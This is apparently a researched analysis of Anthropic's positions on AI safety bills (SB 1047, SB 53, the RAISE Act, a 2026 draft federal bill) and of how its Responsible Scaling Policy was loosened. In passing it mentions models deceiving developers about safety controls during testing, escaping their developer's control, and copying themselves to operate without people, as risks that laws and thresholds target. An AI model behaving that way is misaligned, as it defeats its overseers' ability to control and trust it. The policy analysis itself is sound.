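| Whistleblower scope | Protects employees and contractors who report breaches of the safety duties, or unreasonable risk of critical harm from any model | Cover only false statements about an SSP and failure to follow it; leave out contractors | Kept, contractors included |
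| Perjury | A senior officer certifies compliance under penalty of perjury | Remove | Removed; the officer signs an ordinary statement |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

Another change, which affected the whole bill, required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* says that assurance was probably the higher standard, but that courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years. The change probably made the bill less rigorous about safety and its legal meaning more certain. Dempsey had objected to the old phrase and used the new one in his own proposal, so Anthropic got what it wanted here too.

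### Was it halfway?

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, this time in a letter signed by Dario Amodei. Amodei described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner who later wrote one of the most detailed critiques of the company, thinks Anthropic won more than this suggests. By his count, the legislature fully met five of its requests, partly met three and refused one, a longer deadline for reporting incidents.

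Samin miscounted the refusals, as the table shows. The legislature also kept the customer checks and the scope of whistleblower protection, both of which Amodei listed among the points it had not addressed. Amodei was judging the bill as it stood before a further amendment on 22 August, but that amendment changed neither point. Samin also counted nine requests, but the letter has fifteen.

The final bill met five of Anthropic's fifteen requests in full or very nearly. It dropped the perjury clause and the pricing rule, and it made the quality of an SSP relevant to whether a developer had taken reasonable care. It also let developers publish a redacted SSP and clarified that they could test a model before finishing their assessment of it. The table makes Anthropic look less successful than it was, because it covers only six requests, with one met, two partly met and three refused, and leaves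 out several of these changes.

Another seven requests succeeded in part. Besides the changes to the division and to state suits, developers no longer had to describe repeatable tests before training, but they had to record such detail before release. Fine-tuning counted only if it cost more than $10 million, whereas Anthropic had wanted the threshold to be the greater of $10 million and 10% of the original model's cost. The bill no longer listed deleting a model as a remedy, but it did not add Anthropic's proposed substitute of locking the weights away. Contractors no longer had to run their own complaint channels, but they still could not punish an employee for going to the state. Developers also gained an exemption where the bill strictly conflicted with a federal contract. This partly met Anthropic's request for an exclusion for military and intelligence work, but the catch-all category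 of critical harm stayed.

Three requests failed outright. With half a point for each partial success, Anthropic got 8.5 out of 15, or 57%, so "halfway" is a fair description. Samin's figures would give 6.5 out of 9, or 72%. Splitting up the requests differently would shift these numbers somewhat. They also give perjury the same weight as the Frontier Model Division, which is hard to defend. Most of Dempsey's reasoning was about the division and fines before harm, and Anthropic got much of what it wanted on those issues. Samin therefore has a point if the requests are weighted by how much the company seemed to care about them.

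In some respects the bill became stricter. Annual audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, and the state gained the power to set binding rules for them. The ban on using a dangerously risky model now covered any use beyond training and testing it, which addressed the gap for in-house use that Foley & Lardner had noticed. The attorney general could also seek a court order over any breach, where the July text had allowed this only in cases of harm, theft or an imminent threat. Amodei complained that the attorney general "retains" broad power to seek such orders before harm occurs. That power was actually wider than in July, though the power to fine was much narrower.

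### What Amodei told the governor

Amodei judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", although he was not certain. He thought the burden on companies like Anthropic was feasible, and he praised the duty to adopt an SSP and be honest about it. He noted that some companies still had no such plan, and that nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. He also welcomed tying a company's liability to the quality of its SSP, because this would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk.

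Amodei's reservations were mostly about how the state might use its powers. He thought the rules for auditors were complicated and that, if officials handled them badly, audits might lose their focus on safety. He called court orders issued before any harm had occurred "a vector for overreach". He thought these burdens would probably be manageable if the executive branch showed restraint. He acknowledged that the guidance did not bind companies, and the blogger thezvi read the amended text the same way in *Guide to SB 1047*.

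Amodei also wanted any law on frontier AI to make companies open about their safety practices, give them incentives to make those practices effective, and minimise collateral damage. He conceded that openness alone would let companies publish very weak plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He suggested that stronger incentives might come from liability, private regulators or insurance rules, and that detailed government standards could make sense in perhaps two or three years. But he expected that serious misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons might be possible in one to three years, so by his own estimates it might come before the standards. He recognised that the speed of the technology made regulation both more urgent and harder to get right, and called this a genuine dilemma. His answer was adaptable rules, which is reasonable up to a point, but SB 1047 already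 let companies write and revise their own SSPs.

He blamed part of the opposition to the bill on its supporters, who he thought had realised too late how much burdensome rules could harm their cause. That can only be part of the explanation. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose start-up had backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published an article claiming that the bill's "kill switch" would effectively destroy open-source AI. According to Lovely, in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, the claim was false, but Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress still cited the article prominently. Critics also told developers that an honest mistake in an SSP could send them to jail, which Brookings described as a misrepresentation. Cleaner drafting might have removed some of the excuses for such claims, but opponents were already misdescribing the bill as written.

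### The charges against Anthropic

Some of the best-known criticism misdescribes the July letter. Samin wrote that Anthropic opposed any pre-harm enforcement, opposed requiring companies to develop SSPs, and advocated removing the whistleblower protections. In fact, Anthropic proposed a legal duty to publish an SSP. It accepted that the state could sue before any harm if a company failed to implement its SSP, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It also asked to keep whistleblower protection for employees who reported false statements about an SSP or failure to follow it. The letter may have caused some of the confusion, because Dempsey's summary limits early enforcement to "honesty and transparency" and only the detailed list mentions implementation and imminent risk.

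Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made a similar complaint. He told Vox that Anthropic was trying to prevent enforcement until after a catastrophe, which was "like banning the FDA from requiring clinical trials". This overstates the letter, but the comparison has some force, because Anthropic's proposal would not have let the state require any particular test. If a company published a weak plan, followed it and described it truthfully, the state would have had no case until a catastrophe had happened or was imminent.

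The whistleblower request was also a substantive change. Dempsey worried that loosely written protection would encourage employees to leak trade secrets over matters unrelated to catastrophe. But an employee who believed that the SSP itself was flawed, because a model was dangerous even though the company was following the plan exactly, would have lost the protection the July bill offered.

Tegmark also accused Anthropic of bad faith, saying it had proposed amendments touching on the remit of every committee in the legislature, which would give each committee another chance to kill the bill. He called this "a cynical procedural move". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety, and that the existing version could blunt America's competitive edge. Tegmark's accusation is on the record, but it is about motive. The requested changes did range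 across labour law, liability, cloud computing and state agencies, but most were to cut or narrow provisions already in the bill. The bill went from the Appropriations Committee to final passage in about two weeks, so any attempt to send it back through the committees failed.

Samin argues that Anthropic made the request on customer checks because Amazon, a large cloud provider that had invested heavily in Anthropic, wanted it, and that the checks hardly concerned Anthropic otherwise. Amazon did have an interest in both the checks and Anthropic, as did Google, whose parent company had also invested in Anthropic. But Samin names no source for Amazon's influence on the letter, so the charge rests on inference. The checks would also have affected Anthropic directly. It is one of the few companies that rent enough computing power to train a covered model, so it would have had to give information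 to its providers, and they would have needed the ability to shut down its training runs. Dempsey's stated reason for the request was that the checks duplicated federal requirements and had nothing to do with developer safety, but he did not cite those requirements.

Samin also reports allegations from people he does not name. According to him, Anthropic's leaders at first told staff that a patchwork of state laws would be terrible and that the company should push only for a federal one. The company softened its opposition and wrote the July letter only after staff objected. He says that it kept trying to defeat the bill in private, and that its stance made some allied groups less willing to spend resources on the campaign. Another critic had heard from people in Washington and Europe that Anthropic was more hostile to regulation in private than in public, but could not get any of them to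 go on the record. These accounts could well be true, and people with jobs to protect have good reason to stay anonymous, but outsiders have no way to check them. The preference for federal law is on record, since Anthropic (2025) restated it, with the same complaint about a patchwork, while endorsing a later state bill.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?*, criticised Anthropic for joining TechNet, one of the trade associations that opposed SB 1047. A company can belong to a trade association without sharing all its positions, but its membership gives the association money, standing or both.

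### Whether Anthropic supported the bill

The July letter had "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" in its subject line. The August letter had only the bill's number and Wiener's name. Samin argues that the omission matters because guidance on lobbying in California tells people to put their position in the subject line, and the governor's staff would not have filed the letter as one of support. The July heading shows that Anthropic knew the convention. He suspects that the company wanted to be able to tell Amazon it had not backed the bill, while letting its employees and the safety community think it had.

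He is right about the subject line and the impression the letter left. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* took it as an endorsement with reservations, and Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* recalled that Anthropic "ultimately came out in support". Amodei never wrote that Anthropic supported the bill or asked Newsom to sign it. It is less clear why he didn't. A company that is unsure about a bill may send such a letter, and Amodei did write that he was unsure. It is also hard to believe that the governor's office would misplace a letter from the head of a leading AI company because it lacked a heading.

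Anthropic had promised to support the safety bill if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic requested. The legislature did not make all of them, so Anthropic did not break its word when it did not ask the governor to sign. One can still think it should have asked, because it had judged that the bill's benefits outweighed its drawbacks and had warned that companies lacked the incentive to manage catastrophic risk.

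Anthropic gave the bill more support than most of its rivals did. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, according to Astral Codex Ten, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it. Amodei's letter also undercut the claim that frontier companies could not operate under such a law, because his company would have had to obey it. The Nation had called Anthropic's July position the nearest thing to industry support. Even Samin gives Anthropic and xAI some credit for weakening the case of the bill's more alarmist opponents, and he thinks the other large companies behaved worse. He attributes the difference to Anthropic's need to keep its staff happy. If he is right, staff had more influence at Anthropic than at its rivals, as people who joined the company for its safety mission might have hoped.

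One defender of Anthropic responded on a forum that it was "complicated" whether the company had watered the bill down, but false that it had tried to kill it. In this account, Anthropic wanted to turn a strong bill that could not become law into a weaker one that could. Sceptics asked how anyone knew the strong bill would fail, and whether firm backing from a major AI company might have improved its chances. Both questions are hard to answer because the July version never reached the governor.

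### The veto

Newsom vetoed the weaker version on 29 September 2024, objecting in his veto message that it focused only on the most expensive, large-scale models. Amodei had seen that focus as a point in the bill's favour, telling Newsom that its thresholds were clearly meant for models that took substantial resources to develop and would largely exempt smaller companies. His reservations were about auditing, court orders, customer checks, reporting deadlines and whistleblowers. If Newsom's stated reason was his real one, Anthropic's doubts did not decide the matter.

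Newsom may not have given his real reasons for the veto, since he was under pressure from his own party. Before Amodei's letter, on the same day as the August amendments, members of Congress wrote to Newsom asking for a veto, according to Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*. Lovely considers national Democrats the industry's most powerful allies in the fight. A plain request from Amodei to sign might have given Newsom some political cover against them, or it might have made no difference.

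The July letter's effect on the bill is much easier to see, since Wiener acknowledged it and the texts match in many places. The governor vetoed the amended bill, so the amendments are poor evidence that Anthropic had found a version that could become law, but the veto doesn't show that the original would have done better. The governor then convened a working group of experts, whose report led to SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency.

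## Anthropic's position on later AI laws

Anthropic's reservations about SB 1047 were typical of its later positions. Through 2025 it defended the states' right to regulate AI, but it wanted their laws to deal mostly with disclosure and preferred one federal law to many state ones. In June 2026 it went further and said the government should be able to block dangerous models. Four months later, the press obtained a draft bill by Anthropic that would have made this power hard to use.

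### The ten-year moratorium

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, through a clause in President Trump's tax and spending bill. Amodei opposed the clause in the *New York Times* on 5 June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". Quartz quotes his warning that without a federal plan, states would be unable to act and there would be no national policy either. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought AI might change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to drop the clause.

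Amodei wanted Congress and the White House to set a transparency standard for AI companies that could then supersede state laws, according to *In 10 years, all bets are off* (Edwards, 2025). He objected to overriding state laws without replacing them.

He also wrote that state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome". Mikhail Samin, the campaigner who criticised the SB 1047 letters, rightly sees this as a retreat. In July 2023 Amodei had told the Senate that the law should require tests and audits at regular points during training, and that models should have to pass them before release. Two years later he was asking for neither. Samin is also right that the op-ed's wording would rule out Anthropic's own version of SB 1047, which would have made companies share liability for a catastrophe. But he is wrong that it would rule out making companies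 follow their own safety plans, because three months later Anthropic endorsed a transparency law that requires them to do so.

### New York's RAISE Act

Also in June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill by Assembly Member Alex Bores. The bill would require developers of the largest models to write and follow safety protocols, and would bar them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the maximum fines as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

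Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who speaks for it on policy, listed several concerns on X. He found key definitions too broad, especially that of a "safety incident", which companies would have to report within 72 hours. He thought a company might get no chance to fix a deficient plan before the state took action. He also wrote that the state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies".

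Bores replied that parts of this were misleading or inflammatory. The bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, which he called a very small group with ample resources. Courts typically reserve maximum fines for severe violations. New York's financial firms already had to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, and the bill required only a short initial report. He thought letting companies correct a violation before facing a penalty would make the law ineffective.

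Bores was right about whom the bill covered. LawAI (2025), a legal research group, made the same point in a commentary, noting that very few start-ups have nine-figure computing budgets. Clark may have meant companies that were small compared with Google. The bill would have covered Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, for example, which trains large models without earning revenue. But few readers would think of such a company as a small business, and lobbyists were telling New Yorkers at the time that the bill would hurt start-ups. Samin calls Clark's claim a public lie. It was misleading, but proving it was a lie would require knowing what Clark meant by "smaller".

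Clark's objection to the 72-hour deadline was consistent with Anthropic's earlier objection to the same deadline in SB 1047. New York later accepted some of the other criticism. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the final law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million. The law keeps the 72-hour deadline.

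### Endorsing SB 53

On 8 September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse California's SB 53, Scott Wiener's successor to SB 1047. The endorsement came in the last week of the legislative session, while large business and technology groups still opposed the bill, according to KQED. The legislature passed the bill that week, and Governor Newsom signed it at the end of the month.

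The table compares the law with what Anthropic asked for in 2024. It draws on the company's endorsement and *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a summary of the bill from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

| | Anthropic's request in 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Companies must publish one but decide what goes into it | Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk |
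| Penalties before harm | For failing to write, publish or implement the plan, for materially false statements about it, or for imminent catastrophic risk | Civil penalties for violations, including false statements about risk and failure to follow the framework |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting false statements about the plan or failure to follow it | Protection for reporting violations or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk |
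| Liability | A company shares liability if a weakness in its plan materially contributed to a catastrophe | No new liability |

The first three rows match closely. SB 53 protects whistleblowers more widely than Anthropic had wanted. It also requires developers to give the state confidential summaries of any risk assessments for models they use in-house. They must also report a model that deceives them about its safety controls during testing, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Wiener's office calls this a world first.

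The liability row shows most clearly that Anthropic endorsed a weaker law than the one it had proposed a year earlier. Its 2024 proposal relied on liability in place of state safety standards, and SB 53 has neither. Under SB 53, a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it honestly risks little more than embarrassment. Amodei had warned the governor about this problem with relying on transparency alone.

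Amodei explained this in a long post on X in December 2026, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, which was one of the sources for SB 53, but that the bill's authors had to compromise until at least one other large AI company was willing to be neutral. He drew this lesson from SB 1047, which he was fairly sure could never have become law in its original form. Wiener narrowed SB 53 the week before Anthropic endorsed it, which gives Amodei's account some support. The stronger draft is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much stronger it was.

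In its endorsement, Anthropic argued that without such a law, competition would increasingly tempt companies to cut back their safety work and disclosures. It also said SB 53 could be strengthened in three ways: the threshold of 10^26 training operations might miss some powerful models, developers should give more detail about their tests, and regulators should be able to update the rules. The last two suggestions seem somewhat inconsistent with its 2024 requests for less detail about tests and no new state regulator.

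Wiener said that Anthropic, unlike many AI companies, was always clear about where it stood on safety. He had negotiated with the company over both bills, so his opinion deserves some weight, though he also needed its help to get the second one signed.

### The allegations about private lobbying

Samin says that Anthropic was less friendly to regulation in private than in public. His first example is the European Union's Code of Practice, guidelines that AI companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. He says European policymakers and people at non-profits told him that Anthropic's representatives had opposed compulsory safety policies in private meetings, using the same talking points as OpenAI. He also says that in May 2025 someone told members of Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust of a concern that the company planned to work with competitors to "weaken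 or kill the code".

The first claim comes from several people, but Samin doesn't name them or quote anything from the meetings. The second shows only that somebody was worried about such a plan. Anthropic said in July 2025 that it would sign the code. That makes it less likely that the company tried to block the code, but it could still have helped to weaken the text before signing.

Samin also alleges that in December 2024 Clark tried to persuade Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, to support overriding state AI laws. This allegation is more specific than his other example, and either man could confirm or deny it. But Samin gives no source and says that nobody had reported it before. If the allegation is true, it matters what Clark offered in exchange. Asking for a strong federal law to replace state ones would have fitted Anthropic's openly stated preference for federal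 rules, but asking for the override alone would not.

Samin also quotes a press report that AI companies were often less supportive of regulation in closed meetings in Congress than in public, according to several people who attended or knew of the meetings. The report mentions Amodei among the executives who had called for regulation, but its claim is about the companies as a group.

### The charge of regulatory capture

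Other critics accused Anthropic of wanting too much regulation. The libertarian magazine Reason responded to the moratorium op-ed with *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, which argued that Amodei's proposals would leave Anthropic with less competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made a harsher accusation on X. He said Anthropic was scaring people as part of a strategy of "regulatory capture", meaning using regulation for its own advantage. He also blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

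Amodei replied a week later in a statement pointing out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He said that Anthropic had supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it, and that it had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. He had told KQED the month before that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

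The exemption answers the charge about start-ups well, but it doesn't show that Anthropic gains nothing from the law. By Anthropic's account, SB 53 legally requires practices that it and several competitors already followed, so the law demands little new work from them and more from a large competitor with thinner safety practices. This gives Anthropic a fairly small advantage over some other large AI companies. Meanwhile, Anthropic was making enemies in the government, which buys its products and can restrict its sales. Amodei later wrote that parts of the government had treated the company with hostility partly because of its work on state laws. He also said that Anthropic had paid for efforts to counter Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules. A company looking only for a commercial advantage could have found one that required less spending and political conflict.

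### The 2026 draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, that went well beyond transparency. It called for outside testing of frontier models and a government power to block dangerous ones, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Amodei says Anthropic was the first large AI company to support this and that nobody had pressed it to. That month the company also told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

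On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) summarises Politico's report. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess AI companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

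Safety advocates found the procedure as troubling as the threshold. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, noted that the bill did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators would not need a licence or have to meet common standards, so Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

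The bill would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not have set stricter standards later, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Hashim judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. But he preferred Anthropic's provisions on security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

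Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the thresholds came from California law and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to make the wording on state laws clearer, so that states would be seen to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended going through a court because the power to halt a model is open to abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He compared the procedure to emergency action on workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that a judge can halt work at a dangerous site before hearing the other side, and that a model that might do irreversible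 damage needs a response at least as fast.

Anthropic had reason to fear such a power. In June the government had used export controls to force it to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Amodei also argues for involving the courts on the grounds that agencies with unlimited discretion often become lax, while those that must justify their decisions become more rigorous. That may be a reason to make officials explain their decisions, but it does not explain why the court should weigh only the harm of blocking a model, or why it should give the evaluators' findings no special weight.

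### Comparing public and private positions

People can check the draft bill against Anthropic's public statements, which they can't do with the allegations about Europe and Obernolte. The bill's broad design matches the June framework, with outside evaluators and a power to block models, but the details are weaker than what the company had said in public. In 2025 Anthropic wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, but its bill gave them no such power. It had also told Congress to leave state laws alone unless a rigorous federal law replaced them, then circulated a bill that would have replaced them with rules Hashim considered weaker than the main proposal already before Congress. One of those state laws was Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits. Amodei says Anthropic played a key part in passing the country's strongest state law, in Illinois.

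Amodei insists that the company says the same things in private as in public. He also admits that the draft went too far in overriding state laws, says he had not read it, and describes it as less than a first draft of a full bill. In October, however, Anthropic's spokesperson had introduced it as a set of "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Careless drafting could explain the gap as well as double-dealing could. But if the text had stayed confidential, members of Congress might have assumed that the leading safety-minded company thought it was enough. This makes Samin's claims about other private meetings somewhat more plausible but doesn't confirm any of them.

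Anthropic's public positions had practical value because critics could compare the draft with them, and the company made concessions within days. Amodei has since made more specific promises, saying in December 2026 that Anthropic would support internal risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, waiting periods to slow AI that improves itself, and a power to block unsafe models. He wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. According to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), these proposals were poorly received outside the company. They are much closer to what he told the Senate in 2023 than to his 2025 op-ed.

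## How the text of the Responsible Scaling Policy changed

Anthropic's safety rules are easier to check than its lobbying, because the company keeps every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) online. By July 2026 it had published nine versions and had loosened or dropped several of its promises from 2023. Critics complain that the rules became weaker, that Anthropic announced the changes badly, and that it had presented the rules as binding even though it could revise them. These complaints need separate evidence, and some are stronger than others.

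### Five promises

The biggest changes came in versions 2.0 (2024) and 3.0 (2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The table follows five promises through them. The last column shows where Anthropic told readers it had loosened a promise. The change log is a list of revisions at the back of each version.

| Promise | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 (October 2024, March 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Disclosure |
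|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finances for a pause | Manage plans and finances so that the company can support a pause | Gone; staff should know that pauses are possible | None | Missing from the change log |
| Defining the next ASL | Define ASL-4 abilities and tests before training an ASL-3 model | 2.0: add ASL-4 thresholds later, and check models against them before release. 2.1: thresholds added, promise of tests dropped | No further ASLs | In the change log of 2.1, but not in the website summary |
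| Numerical test thresholds | 50% success on listed autonomy tasks; a sixfold safety margin | A written case that the model is far enough from each threshold | Published reports giving the evidence and Anthropic's judgement of the risk | In the change log of 2.0 |
| Exception when rivals lack safeguards | Only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Whenever another developer passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | No exception needed, because the stronger safeguards are now only recommendations | 2.0: missing from the change log. 3.0: explained in the introduction |
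| Pause commitment | Pause training or delay release if safeguards are not ready | Kept, with temporary safeguards as an alternative | Dropped, apart from delays that depend on what rivals do | Explained in the introduction to 3.0 |

The promise about finances made the pause commitment more believable. In 2023 Anthropic planned to keep supplying its partners with existing models during a pause, so some income would have continued. A company can afford to pause if it has budgeted for months without a new model, but if it has promised investors rapid growth, it may be unable to pause even when its policy requires it.

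### From test scores to written arguments

Under version 1.0, Anthropic would treat a model as showing early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without people if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks. If a model reached this or a similar threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the result. If it decided the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one, get the board's approval and resume training. If the model was close to dangerous, training would stay on hold until the company had defined the next safety level and put that level's security measures in place. If the model was already dangerous, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and senior staff would consider deleting them.

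The sixfold safety margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests so that a model could not reach the danger point without a warning, provided that the tests worked. Suppose that a model triggers the warning at 1 unit of effective computation (a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power) and the danger begins at 6. A model tested at 0.9 units would not trigger the warning, but it would at the next test, at 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 units, well short of 6.

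Version 2.0 removed the 50% mark and the sixfold margin. Anthropic would write a report arguing that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, would decide whether the argument was good enough. The longest allowed gap between full rounds of testing grew from three months to six. The autonomy threshold, which had required ASL-3 safeguards, became a "checkpoint" that called for more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic said it no longer thought the abilities it originally had in mind needed that much protection.

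SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, criticised the rewrite that October for replacing measurable thresholds with looser descriptions. Outsiders can more easily tell whether a company has ignored a measurable threshold than show that its written argument fell short.

Anthropic argued for flexibility in the change log. It said that fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger much too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also said that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality, and that the science of testing was too immature to show how large the margin should be. Most of these are good reasons to revise the numbers, but the last is a poor reason to give up a fixed margin, since people usually want more room for error when they trust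 their measurements less. Version 2.0 still called for some margin but did not specify how much.

SaferAI's criticism applies more to the tests than to the thresholds, because one of the new thresholds was partly numerical. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by speeding up AI development so much that two years' progress happened in one. Anthropic estimated that effective computation had been growing each year by a factor of 4.2 from more computing power, 2.8 from better algorithms, and 3 from improvements after training. These multiply to about 35 a year, so two years' progress in one would be a factor of 35² ≈ 1,200, which the company rounded to 1,000. One forum user objected that by the time anyone had observed a thousandfold increase in one year, progress would already be faster than that. Anthropic also counted projected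 increases, which require judgement.

Version 2.0 was stricter in one respect. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic also promised to hire an outsider about once a year to check that it was following its procedures.

Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic listed four minor lapses from the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced the listed autonomy tasks with others, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and not designed the tests in one field to give the required sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk, which is plausible, and it deserves credit for publishing the list. But it dealt with the late tests and the missing margin by relaxing both rules. It blamed the change of tasks partly on an ambiguity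 in the policy. A forum critic disagreed, and the 2023 text supports the critic, because it defined the threshold as success on the original tasks.

Another critic wrote that version 2.0 had replaced test results with the personal judgement of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who had just become Responsible Scaling Officer. A reader pointed out that version 1.0 had not spelled out its tests in full either, and that the two men could only accept or reject a case that staff had already made. The critic withdrew those points but maintained the main objection, that a trigger that used to depend on a score now depended on an internal process that outsiders could not see.

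### The exception for careless rivals

Version 1.0 had a narrow exception for emergencies such as a reckless rogue state. It was meant for cases where AI would help in the defence, and Anthropic was to consult governments first and publish its reasons as far as possible.

Version 2.0 replaced this clause with a footnote. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the existing danger, a kind of comparison that version 1.0 had ruled out. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the American government to act.

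The new exception was much easier to meet, because a competitor with weaker safeguards is close to normal in the industry, while a rogue state on the brink of disaster is a rare emergency. The change log of version 2.0, which Anthropic introduced as a description of the "most notable changes", does not mention this change.

### The ASL-4 dispute

To keep its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 in advance, Anthropic had to describe the dangerous abilities and design "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to them. The timing mattered because a company that defines the next level of danger after building a model that might reach it has a reason to set the threshold high.

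In version 2.0, Anthropic promised only to add ASL-4 thresholds later and to check a model against them before releasing it under ASL-3. Version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 31 March 2025, added the thresholds. A model would reach the new weapons threshold if it could help a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists do roughly what a world-class state bioweapons programme can. Anthropic also split the AI research threshold in two, with AI R&D-4 for automating an entry-level researcher and AI R&D-5 for dramatically speeding up AI development. It wrote in the change log that it had decided "not to maintain a commitment" to define the next level's tests in advance. It argued that dangerous abilities did not come in neat levels, so it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

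Less than two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. The burden of proof in version 2.0 had worked as intended. But Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had reached ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

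After Lovely published his article, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations, which the policy still lacked. He also corrected his article. He had written that Anthropic's version history did not flag the change, and he added that a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it.

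Both sides described the text accurately. Anthropic had retained the part of its promise about thresholds and dropped the part about tests. It disclosed this on the last page of an 18-page document. In its website summary of version 2.1, it mentioned the new thresholds and the promise to reconsider them, but not that it had dropped the promise about tests. Lovely's word "quietly" is therefore fair, but it would be unfair to accuse Anthropic of concealment. Anthropic must have had some way of assessing whether Opus 4 needed ASL-4, since it said it had ruled this out, but outsiders could no longer learn in advance which results would count as a warning.

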